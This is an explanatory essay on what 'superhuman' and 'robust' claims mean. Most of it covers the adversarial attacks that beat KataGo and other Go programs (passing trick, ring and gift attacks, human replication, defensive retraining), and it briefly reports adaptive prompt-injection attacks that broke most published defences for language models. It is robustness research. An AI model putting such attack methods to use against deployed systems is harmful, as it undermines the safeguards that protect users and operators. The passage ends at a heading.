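# Should AI Capability and Robustness Claims Be Measured Against Tool-Assisted Adversaries?

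## What "superhuman" and "robust" claim, and against whom

A computer program for the board game Go beats every professional player it meets. Researchers train a second program to search for a weakness in the first, and it finds one. An amateur studies the second program's games and then beats the first program without a computer's help during play.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports defeats of KataGo, then the strongest Go program open to the public. The defeats were real, but people had good evidence when they called KataGo superhuman, which raises the question of whether it ever was.

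Researchers call an AI system superhuman at a task when it does the task better than people do, and robust when it withstands attempts to make it fail. Robustness matters most where somebody stands to gain from a failure, as a spammer does when a filter lets a message through. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" "a vague term". Much of the vagueness comes from not specifying which people the system is compared with. "Robust" is similarly vague when used without specifying which attackers the system can withstand.

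### Which humans, under which conditions

A system S is superhuman at a task T if it outperforms every member of a group of people H under conditions C. People who make this claim usually name S and T but leave the listener to guess H and C.

The choice of H alone can determine whether a system counts as superhuman. On Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* scale, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the top grade is for systems that outperform 100% of humans. The chess engine Stockfish has that grade. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, is one grade lower, among systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

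Whether a program counts as superhuman on Atari video games depends on which humans it is compared with. The usual human score comes from a beginner. Researchers set that score at 100% and a random player's at 0%, and on this scale a learning program called Rainbow had a median of about 200% across the games. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) puts the human world records on the same scale, where their median is about 4,400%.

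H can also consist of organisations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) characterises superintelligence as greater cognitive capability than that of large human organisations. Organisations own computers, so this comparison is already with people who have tools, unless C excludes the computers.

The meaning of a "superhuman" claim depends as much on the conditions people worked under as on who they were. Deep Blue faced a world champion playing at full effort. When language programs overtook the "human baseline" on popular reading tests, the humans were often crowdworkers. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how those human scores were produced in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* On one set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 items, about 3% of the test, while the programs answered all of it. On another task, pay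 averaged $3.60 an hour.

One remedy is to match the conditions. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. Matching them is difficult because they also want to test each system with its built-in tools, which they concede is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A more modest remedy is disclosure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks evaluators to state how many people took the human test and how it differed from the model's.

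The verb "outperforms" needs a number as well. In games the usual one is the Elo rating, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts the score between two players. (Researchers now rank AI models on the same scale, as *ArtifactArena* (2026) does by the things they build.) Let s be a player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. The rating gap is then

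d = 400 log₁₀(s / (1 − s)).

A player who wins 60 games out of 100 and loses the rest has s = 0.6, so the gap is 400 × log₁₀ 1.5, or about 70 points. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Wang and colleagues reserve "strongly superhuman" for a Go program that would win at least 90% of its games against the strongest living player, a gap of at least about 380 points. The formula gives no finite gap for a perfect score, and the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), lists a notional 800 in its tables. Short matches leave considerable uncertainty about the true win rate. Wang and colleagues calculate that 20 wins in 20 games establish, at 95% confidence, only that it is above about 83%.

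Testers play a program against champions and infer that it would also beat weaker players. This inference depends on transitivity, meaning that if the program beats the champion and the champion beats the amateur, the program should beat the amateur. Elo ratings depend on the same assumption. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated contests between language models and found ratings that put the models in the wrong order when two of them were nearly equal in strength. This is a mild problem. The amateur's win at Go is more serious, because a player whom any champion would beat reliably beats a program that beats champions.

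### Comparators, adversaries and the timing of help

A person with a tool can play two roles in a test. A comparator does the same task as the system, and the results show which does it better. An adversary tries to make the system fail, and may have no skill at the task. For example, a spammer can get an advertisement past a spam filter without being good at sorting mail.

Go blurs this distinction because making a Go program fail means beating it at Go, so a single loss can count against both claims. Even ordinary play partly resembles an attack. Wang and colleagues point out that people on public Go servers can play the same program repeatedly and adjust their strategy while the program stays the same.

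Allowing tools affects the two claims very differently. Suppose H includes people who may consult any software during play, on hardware as good as the system's own. One of them could run a copy of S and repeat its moves. S cannot outperform its own moves, so no system would ever count as superhuman against that group. A demand that S outperform tool-assisted comparators therefore makes sense only if it specifies which tools they may use. A demand that S withstand tool-assisted adversaries is severe but coherent, because a perfect player of a two-player game would get at least a fair result, on average, against any opponent with any equipment.

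The timing of the help matters too. Live help comes during the contest and counts as cheating on a Go server. Preparation help comes beforehand, and whatever the tool finds must be simple enough for a person to understand, remember and carry out alone. The amateur had only preparation help. Disqualifying the win for that reason would be odd, since professionals also study with Go programs, including KataGo, and a rule against software in preparation would remove many of the strongest players from H.

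The answer to the puzzle therefore depends on how C treats knowledge. If H is everybody, the amateur was always a member of H, and only the amateur's knowledge changed. If C means "with the knowledge Go players had before the attack came out", KataGo was, on all the evidence, superhuman. If C allows any method that a person can learn and then use unaided, KataGo was never superhuman, although nobody knew that before the attack.

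### Which attackers, with what budget

The robustness claim also leaves out the attackers, their budget and the acceptable failure rate. S is robust if no attacker in a class A, with a budget B, makes S fail more than a fraction p of the time. The budget may be time, money, computing power or a number of attempts. The choice of A and B can make every system robust, if A is empty, or almost none, if A and B have no limits.

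This is a claim about worst-case performance, meaning how S does against the opponents or inputs that hurt it most. Most test scores and ratings measure average-case performance, which is how S does against typical ones. A program that always beats 999 opponents out of 1,000 and always loses to the remaining one scores 99.9% on average but zero in the worst case. The average is a fair guide as long as that opponent stays rare, but it won't stay rare if others can copy how it wins.

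Security researchers fix A by writing down a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources the attacker has. In the Go work, the attacker wants to win by legal moves against a program whose strategy stays fixed. The attacker has gray-box access, which means they can run the program's neural network on any position. Black-box access gives only the program's final outputs, while white-box access adds the network's weights, the numbers set in training, to gray-box access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box" even for attackers who see the scores a model gives to every possible output, which is close to what the Go researchers call gray-box. The phrase "robust to black-box attacks" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies what the attacker can see.

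Researchers disagree about how to set B. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power because they want to learn whether a defence works at all, rather than how hard it is to break. They accept that some real defences, such as encryption, are safe because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day doesn't qualify for this exception. Wang and colleagues keep count of the attacker's computing power, which makes sense for Go because with enough of it anyone could train a better all-round player, and a loss to a better player reveals no particular flaw. No program plays Go perfectly, so weak spots must exist, and it is more informative to measure how much computing power it takes to find one.

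The last choice is between fixed and adaptive attacks. In a fixed attack, the tester runs a standard list of known tricks regardless of the defence and counts how many work. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, or at least watches how it responds, and changes the attack accordingly.

A low success rate for fixed attacks is little evidence of how well a defence will hold against attackers who can adapt to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that a language model will read. On one small model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded in 21.7% of attempts on average, and the best adaptive attack in 41.8%. The adaptive tests used a subset of 40 vulnerable cases because of their cost, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.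 Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that Go programs able to withstand a known attack lost again once the attacker retrained.

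### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss, exploitability measures a strategy's worst case exactly. The value of the game is what a player gets when both sides play perfectly, and a best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines a strategy's exploitability as the payoff of a best response to it minus the value of the game to the responding player.

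In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. This player breaks even on average against an opponent who picks at random, so the results of such games would not reveal a weakness, however many were played. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock (40%), loses to scissors (30%) and ties otherwise, so the player averages 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 points a game. No other strategy does better against this player, so the exploitability is 0.1.

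Always playing paper is a bad strategy in general, since it loses every game to a player who always plays scissors. The 40-30-30 player beats the one who always plays scissors by 0.1 points a game. The three strategies therefore form a cycle, and no set of ratings can put them in an order that predicts all three results. Always playing paper is a simple example of an adversarial policy, a strategy trained to beat one particular system that may be weak against everyone else.

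Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can compute the best response to a Go program the way one can by hand in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers instead train an attacker, whose winnings give a lower bound on how exploitable the program is. A successful attack therefore proves a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the search was too short or covered the wrong strategies.

Even an exact exploitability figure would not show how well a program usually plays. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, because both lose every game to a best response. The paper suggests also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win. An attacker needs no training to beat the program that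 always resigns, but may need a lot to beat the strong one.

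## How an amateur beat the strongest Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move once placed. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board.

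A group is alive when the opponent cannot capture it even with perfect play. Most living groups enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in one eye while the other is open has no liberties, so the opponent can fill neither. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead. Players usually leave dead stones on the board because capturing them takes moves and gains nothing. When two groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the one that runs out of liberties first normally dies, so players have to count liberties accurately. The game ends when both players pass in turn, and whoever holds more of the board wins.

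### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a policy, which gives each possible next move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. The network learned both from games KataGo played against itself, a method called self-play.

Before each move KataGo also runs a tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The search walks down the tree from the current position, and at each step it takes the move with the highest

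V + αP√N / (1 + n).

Here n is the number of positions the search has examined after that move, V is their average value, and P is the policy's probability for the move. N is the total number of positions examined after all the available moves, and α is a constant. A move the policy favours starts with a large bonus, which shrinks as the search examines more positions after that move. When the search ends, KataGo normally plays the move it has examined most. The visit count is the size of the whole search tree.

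KataGo's search uses the same network on the opponent's turns, with the sign of its evaluations reversed. The search therefore models an opponent who evaluates the board exactly as KataGo does, and an error in the network affects both sides of the search.

More visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest version available in mid-2022. They estimate its rating without search at about 2,740, the level of a weak professional, when the best human was rated 3,845. They consider it superhuman above 128 visits and estimate its rating at about 4,500 at 512 visits. These figures come from a chain of comparisons between programs, starting with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. Each comparison assumes that playing strength is transitive.

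### Training a program to beat one opponent

The attacking program uses KataGo's design but has a smaller network, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. It started from random weights because gray-box access did not let the researchers copy KataGo's.

In self-play, a program improves by playing a copy of itself. The attacker instead played a copy of KataGo, called the victim, that did not learn from the games. The researchers trained the attacker only on data from its own turns, because data from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

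The researchers also changed the attacker's search. Whenever it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the modified search draws the move from KataGo's own policy. An ordinary search would have modeled KataGo as picking moves the way the attacker does. The modified search takes little extra compute, but it underestimates KataGo because it leaves out KataGo's ability to look ahead. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of those points. This multiplies the compute by KataGo's visit count, so the researchers used it only in limited tests.

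A program with random weights loses every game to a champion and learns little from losing. The researchers therefore trained the attacker on a curriculum, which had 28 stages for their second attack. It began with an early, weak version of KataGo playing without search, and moved to a later version each time the attacker won more than half its games. Once the attacker reached the newest version, the researchers kept roughly doubling the victim's visits, up to 131,072. The attacker needed only 600 visits a move in the main tests.

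Timbers and colleagues had used a similar method against a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the copy played with 800 visits, but nobody had tested that copy against people. Wang and colleagues, whose estimates of its strength range from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman, wanted a target that was undoubtedly superhuman.

### The passing trick

The first attack took 20.4 GPU-days to train, equivalent to running a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor for 20.4 days. The attacker secured one corner, let KataGo spread over the rest of the board, placed a few stones in KataGo's area and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game.

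Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, taken them off, and given KataGo the win. The computer rules in these tests remove stones only if they could not live even if the opponent stopped defending. An empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player. KataGo's huge area therefore scored almost nothing beyond its own stones, and the corner decided the game.

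The attacker won 99.9% of its games this way against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted on average a win by about 134 points when the program was one move from losing by about 86. With search, the attacker's win rate fell to 15% at 8 visits, and at 32 or more it could no longer exploit KataGo. The workshop paper that first reported the attack, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, 2022), had given a win rate of over 80% against KataGo at near-superhuman settings. The team later repeated the evaluation with settings closer to match play.

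Some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit, since it works only under computer scoring. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) reply in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that KataGo has no built-in representation of how people play, so its safety under human rules is largely luck. KataGo did lose under the rules it was set to use, with its optional human-style passing features switched off. But the sceptics had a point, because the loss exposed a mistake about when to stop playing and gave little evidence about whether KataGo could be outplayed on the board.

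The researchers then patched KataGo by forbidding it to pass while it still had a legal move outside territory it held for certain. The patched version won all 1,000 games against the passing attacker and was about as strong as before in ordinary play. The patch also created a small weakness, because in some positions whoever moves next loses stones, and the patched program could not pass to avoid the loss.

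### The ring attack

Against the patched KataGo, the same training method produced a completely different strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, analysed a typical game, in which KataGo had 1,600 visits. The attacker opened so badly that before move 10 KataGo's network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 90%. From move 20, the attacker built a small group that any player would call dead in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined up into a ring. From move 74, the attacker took more than 100 moves to enclose the ring from the outside.

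KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. Pelrine judged that even someone who had played for a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring, and therefore the game. In most such games, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

The attacker won most of its games even when KataGo searched very heavily:

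| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | original | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Still, 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the attacker used only 600 visits.

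More search helps KataGo. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the attacker had partly adjusted to deep search by laying longer traps. KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture in games with the heavier search, compared with 6.4 in games with the lighter search. In five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion.

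The ring attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train, or about six years on a single GPU. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the attacker used at most 14% as much compute. Tseng and colleagues later put KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the figure to about 10%. An earlier version of the attacker, trained for 1,206 GPU-days, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Much of the attacker's compute was used late in the curriculum, when the victim searched deeply in every training game. The attacker trained on about 1 million games, compared with about 57 million for KataGo.

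For a threat model, finding the attack and repeating it take very different amounts of effort. The researchers had to run the search only once, and afterwards anyone could study the games.

### Pelrine's games

Pelrine played the ring attack himself, without a computer's help during play, against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the public Go server KGS. Its operators had no connection with the researchers. He won 14 games out of 15. In the other game he captured the ring as planned, but JBXKata005 had enough points elsewhere to win.

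He then gave JBXKata005 a head start of 3, 5 and finally 9 stones, and won each time. Wang and colleagues say that a professional with a 9-stone head start would almost never lose to any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits a move, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The KataGo network he beat was newer than the one the attacker had trained against, and probably at least as strong.

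His game against KataGo at 100,000 visits shows how little calculation the method requires. He had placed the inner group by move 36, and by move 122 he had surrounded the ring that KataGo built around it. KataGo resigned at move 210. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game, which takes ordinary Go skill.

The amateur had studied the attacking program's game records and used no other algorithmic assistance, according to *Human games*, a page on the researchers' website. He knew those records very well because he was a co-author of the research and wrote its analysis of the attacker's play. He was also already a strong player. *Game analysis*, on the same website, gives his grade as 6 dan, and Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur ranking. Vice also writes that he won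 by using another program's "suggestions", which could be mistaken for live help. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* is clearer that he played without further computer help.

The attack is therefore within reach of a skilled amateur who has seen how it works, which is a narrower claim than that anybody can do it. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* turns the method into a short recipe and warns most readers that they would fail with it, since 6 dan is roughly comparable to an international master in chess. Other strong players did repeat the attack, against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and two more programs, Sai and FineArt. (Whether such wins belong to the person or to the computer that found the method is a separate dispute.)

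### One rating cannot describe all three players

Take the attacker's 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 visits and put it into the Elo formula:

d = 400 log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 620.

The attacker should therefore be rated about 620 points above KataGo. KataGo's rating at 4,096 visits is above 4,500, so the attacker's would be above 5,100, more than 1,200 points higher than the best human player's.

The attacker plays like a beginner. Wang and colleagues ran it as a public player on KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice grade. (Kyu grades count down to 1 as players improve, and dan grades then count up.) Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, beat the attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The attacker may have been at some disadvantage, because its search modelled human opponents as if they were KataGo. The researchers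 doubt that modelling humans more accurately would have changed much, since the attacker did poorly even against versions of KataGo that it had not trained on.

So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors. No ratings fit such a cycle, and the error can be large. Suppose for simplicity that each player wins 97% of its games against the one it beats, and that all pairs play equally often. Each player then scores 50% overall, so the best-fitting ratings are equal. Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate in every pairing, which is off by 47 percentage points each time.

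KataGo's rating also depends on which opponents it plays. If it scores 99% against a field of equally rated players, it is about 800 points better than they are. If a tenth of those players then learn the ring attack and KataGo scores only 3% against that tenth, its overall score falls to 89.4% and its lead to about 370 points, even though KataGo itself has not changed.

The ring attack challenges some researchers' earlier argument that cycles gradually disappear as players of real games get better, and that ratings should therefore be most trustworthy for the strongest players. One member of the cycle in this attack is a program far stronger than any human.

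### Programs the attacker had not trained on

Wang and colleagues next ran the ring attacker against two other strong programs without any further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). In these games the attacker's search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponent.

Those rates are low, and they are imprecise because there were so few wins. Wang pointed out in an online comment that a player who scored 3.5% against the world's top human would have a rating of around 3,250, high enough to rank in the top 250. The novice-level attacker got that score against a program stronger than any human, and it won by capturing rings.

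Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero than the attacking program had. The settings differed, so the two records are not strictly comparable, but he won even when Leela Zero used 100,000 visits, while the attacking program had faced it at no more than 40,000. A likely reason is that he had learned a general idea from the games and could adapt it to a new opponent, while the attacking program's play was tuned to KataGo's replies. If so, testing only whether an automated attack transfers will understate the danger from a person who understands the attack.

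In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered a hypothesis about why separately trained programs share the flaw. These programs use convolutional networks, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points of the board. A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. If the total from a stone's eastern neighbour is three and the stone has one liberty of its own, the network adds one and passes four to the west.

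This gives the right answer on a line of stones or a branching shape. On a ring, the total can circle back and include the same liberties again. After two laps, the network would count a ring's six liberties as twelve, and a group with twelve liberties looks safe. To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already included. Wu estimates that large rings that matter to the result occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play did little to train the network to use the harder method.

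Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right, but said he had no explicit evidence for the counting mechanism itself. There is good evidence that the ring shape matters. KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when Wu broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded. He also tried test positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged rings. When Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing a single stone, a few channels in one late layer of KataGo's network changed markedly. These results don't show that the network counts liberties twice, because they would also fit any explanation in which large rings are too rare in the training games.

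One explanation suggests using a new kind of network, and the other suggests training on more ring positions. Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training games in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues later tested the network explanation by training a Go program without a convolutional network.

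## Go programs trained to resist the attack

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: the program without a convolutional network, KataGo networks trained on hand-made ring positions, and nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. Go looked like a promising place to build a robust system because the best programs play far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a program in a zero-sum game can become harder to exploit without becoming weaker. The ring attack is also simple enough that a novice can learn to defend against it from a short explanation.

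For each defence, the researchers trained a new attacker against the defended program, using the same method and gray-box access as Wang and colleagues. The defended programs withstood the original ring attacker almost completely, but lost to the new attackers.

### Hand-made attack positions

In December 2022, David Wu began adding hand-written ring positions to KataGo's training, and 0.08% of its self-play games started from one. Go players online kept finding new ring positions, and the share of games that began from prepared positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

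The training worked well against the original attacker. The undefended KataGo had lost every game to it when playing without search. The May 2023 network, also without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against that network, and the attacker won 47% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move.

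With further training against the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues produced a ring attacker that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and the researchers suspect that KataGo's new training had stopped other versions of the attack from working.

The researchers trained another attacker from an early copy that had not yet learned about rings, and it found a new strategy, the "gift attack". KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones in an exchange that would normally let KataGo capture one back. Go's superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, and the attacker arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. This brings a dead group of the attacker's stones back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves superko forbids, and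 the gift would gain it nothing even without the rule. The gift attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training games. By May, the December ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all of its roughly 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then resumed training again, for 293 GPU-days, and produced an attacker that builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped the run to save computing power.

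### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's training used few attack positions, and people had to write them. Tseng and colleagues generated attack games automatically and made them a larger share of the training. They started with the undefended KataGo of mid-2022 and the original ring attacker. In each round KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, which preserved its general strength. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the improved KataGo.

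In every round, KataGo soon learned to beat the attacker it was training against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, although the attacker still played Go poorly. After nine rounds the researchers trained the attacker one last time, and it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All nine attackers captured rings, but the rings differed in size, in position on the board, and above all in the small group inside them. A person who knows how to beat one version of the attack almost certainly knows how to beat them all, but KataGo had to learn each version more or less separately.

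The nine rounds of training made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final network was about 107 Elo points weaker than the one the researchers started from, though its estimated rating of about 5,000 is still far above any human's. When the two networks played each other, the undefended one won 66% of games, a higher rate than the ninth attacker's 59%. The undefended network won because it was the better player, whereas the attacker, with far less search and a much smaller network, won by capturing rings. A win rate therefore isn't enough to identify an exploit without knowing who won and how much computation the winner used.

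The researchers also trained two attackers that had never played against the networks from the intermediate rounds. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits.

### A Go program without convolutions

Wu had suspected convolutional layers, which connect only neighbouring points. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, a single layer can connect every part of the board to every other part. Tseng and colleagues built a 16-layer vision transformer, a version designed for images, and trained it from scratch on games it played against itself. If they had used KataGo's games, the network could have learned KataGo's mistakes along with its skill.

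The transformer was barely superhuman. The researchers estimate its rating at 3,974 with 65,536 visits, while the highest rating any human had reached was 3,877. A faster but slightly weaker setup won two out of three games against professionals.

The original ring attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

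Two further tests link these losses to rings and to a weakness that isn't peculiar to transformers. On an 11 by 11 board, the researchers constructed a position that contained a ring and in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate dropped to 1.7%. They also trained a small convolutional network in the same way, and the attacker that had trained against the transformer beat that network too.

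Convolutions therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers mainly suspect self-play, because an opponent that judges positions exactly as the program does may never force it to correct a faulty shortcut. They don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

Wu's mechanism could still explain why KataGo fails, and transformers could fail for some other reason. A much deeper transformer might also do better. The type of network seems to affect how severe the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes ResTNet, a hybrid that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. On ring positions from the original attack, the hybrid's average probability of being misled by the attack was 23.9%, compared with 70.4% for the ordinary network. This attack was fixed, and the paper leaves others to future work, so it's unknown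 how the hybrid would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

### What the defences gained

The table gives the main results from Tseng and colleagues. The attacker's training compute is shown as a percentage of the victim's and includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker from which the new one started. Every attacker examined 600 positions per move.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Attack | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
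|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | 4,096 | original ring | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | ring | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | gift | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | ring | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | ring | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | large ring | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | large ring | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | ring, trained separately | 5% | 81% |
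| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | ring, ninth attacker | 26% | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | ring, ninth attacker | 26% | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | ring | 467% | 78% |

Extra search protects KataGo much better now that it has been trained to resist the attack. The undefended version lost 72% of games even with 10 million visits per move, while the December 2023 network lost 27% with less than a hundredth as many visits. The gift attack and the two separately trained ring attacks nearly stop working when KataGo searches deeply.

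Attackers also took more compute to train, as FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the tests, notes in its summary *Beyond the Board*. The original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days. The one that beat KataGo's May 2024 network took 3,671, including the training it inherited from an earlier attacker. But somebody who already had that earlier attacker would have needed only the last 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

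The defences made some attacks hard for an unaided person to copy. Pelrine prepared for the new attacks as he had for the original. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo had a single visit, and failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. He needed more than 20 attempts to copy the ring attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He found the large ring attack much easier and beat the same network on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

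Defending against a known attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, KataGo's defensive training took 282 GPU-days, while the attackers' training took 5,114, about 18 times as much. At 4,096 visits, the two newest known attacks won only 3% and 0% of games against the May 2024 network, so a tester who used a fixed list of known attacks would have concluded that it was almost immune. Training a new attacker would have revealed a 75% failure rate at the same number of visits.

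This imbalance gives some hope for the defence. If researchers could find attacks more efficiently, they could train a program on many more of them, perhaps eventually enough to make it robust. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning during an attack, which their tests did not allow.

### Three definitions of robustness

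The paper defines robustness for a Go program in three ways. One of these, human robustness, concerns failures that a person would have avoided. A system is human-robust in a given environment if an all-knowing observer could find no moments when handing its decisions to a person of ordinary skill would lead to a substantially better result. The improvement counts only if the person would achieve it consistently, on purpose and without hindsight.

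The term "ordinary skill" comes from patent law, and substituting amateurs, professionals or world champions makes the standard stricter. The words "on purpose" exclude habits that help only by luck. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which could stop a ring attack by accident, but they would lose this protection as they improved. For Go, E is the set of opponents that somebody could train with gray-box access to S and a reasonable amount of compute.

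This definition sets different rules for the comparator and the adversary. The comparator is a person who plays in S's place with only ordinary skill. The adversary plays against S and may be a program that spent months searching for S's weaknesses.

The arrangement distinguishes being outplayed from blundering. If S loses to a much stronger Go program, an ordinary player who took over would lose too, so the defeat doesn't count against S. Against the ring attacker, an amateur who takes over in time can capture the small group inside the ring and save the game. None of the defended programs meets even this amateur version of the standard.

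The observer gives the comparator some help, because being called in at a particular moment hints that something is wrong. Tseng and colleagues accept this as a compromise. A person choosing the moments alone would have to foresee S's mistakes or play better than S throughout, and a person with hindsight would already know the answer. The definition is also limited because it ignores any weakness people share with the program, however easily an attacker could exploit it.

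The training-compute robustness of a program π, written R(p), is the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins at least a fraction 1 − p of games against π and uses no more compute per move than π does. The original attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits after 2,223 GPU-days of training, so R(0.03) for KataGo at that setting is at most 2,223 GPU-days. Experiments can only give upper bounds on R(p), since an undiscovered attack may need less compute.

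Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an attacker improve when it gets more computation per move. For comparison, the researchers measured how quickly each program improved with more search against a copy of itself whose search budget stayed fixed. Extra search improved results more slowly against the strongest attackers than against the copy. KataGo overcame the gift attack fairly efficiently with more search, even though a person would never have offered the gift, so the same program can do well on this measure and fail on human robustness.

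### The copy bound

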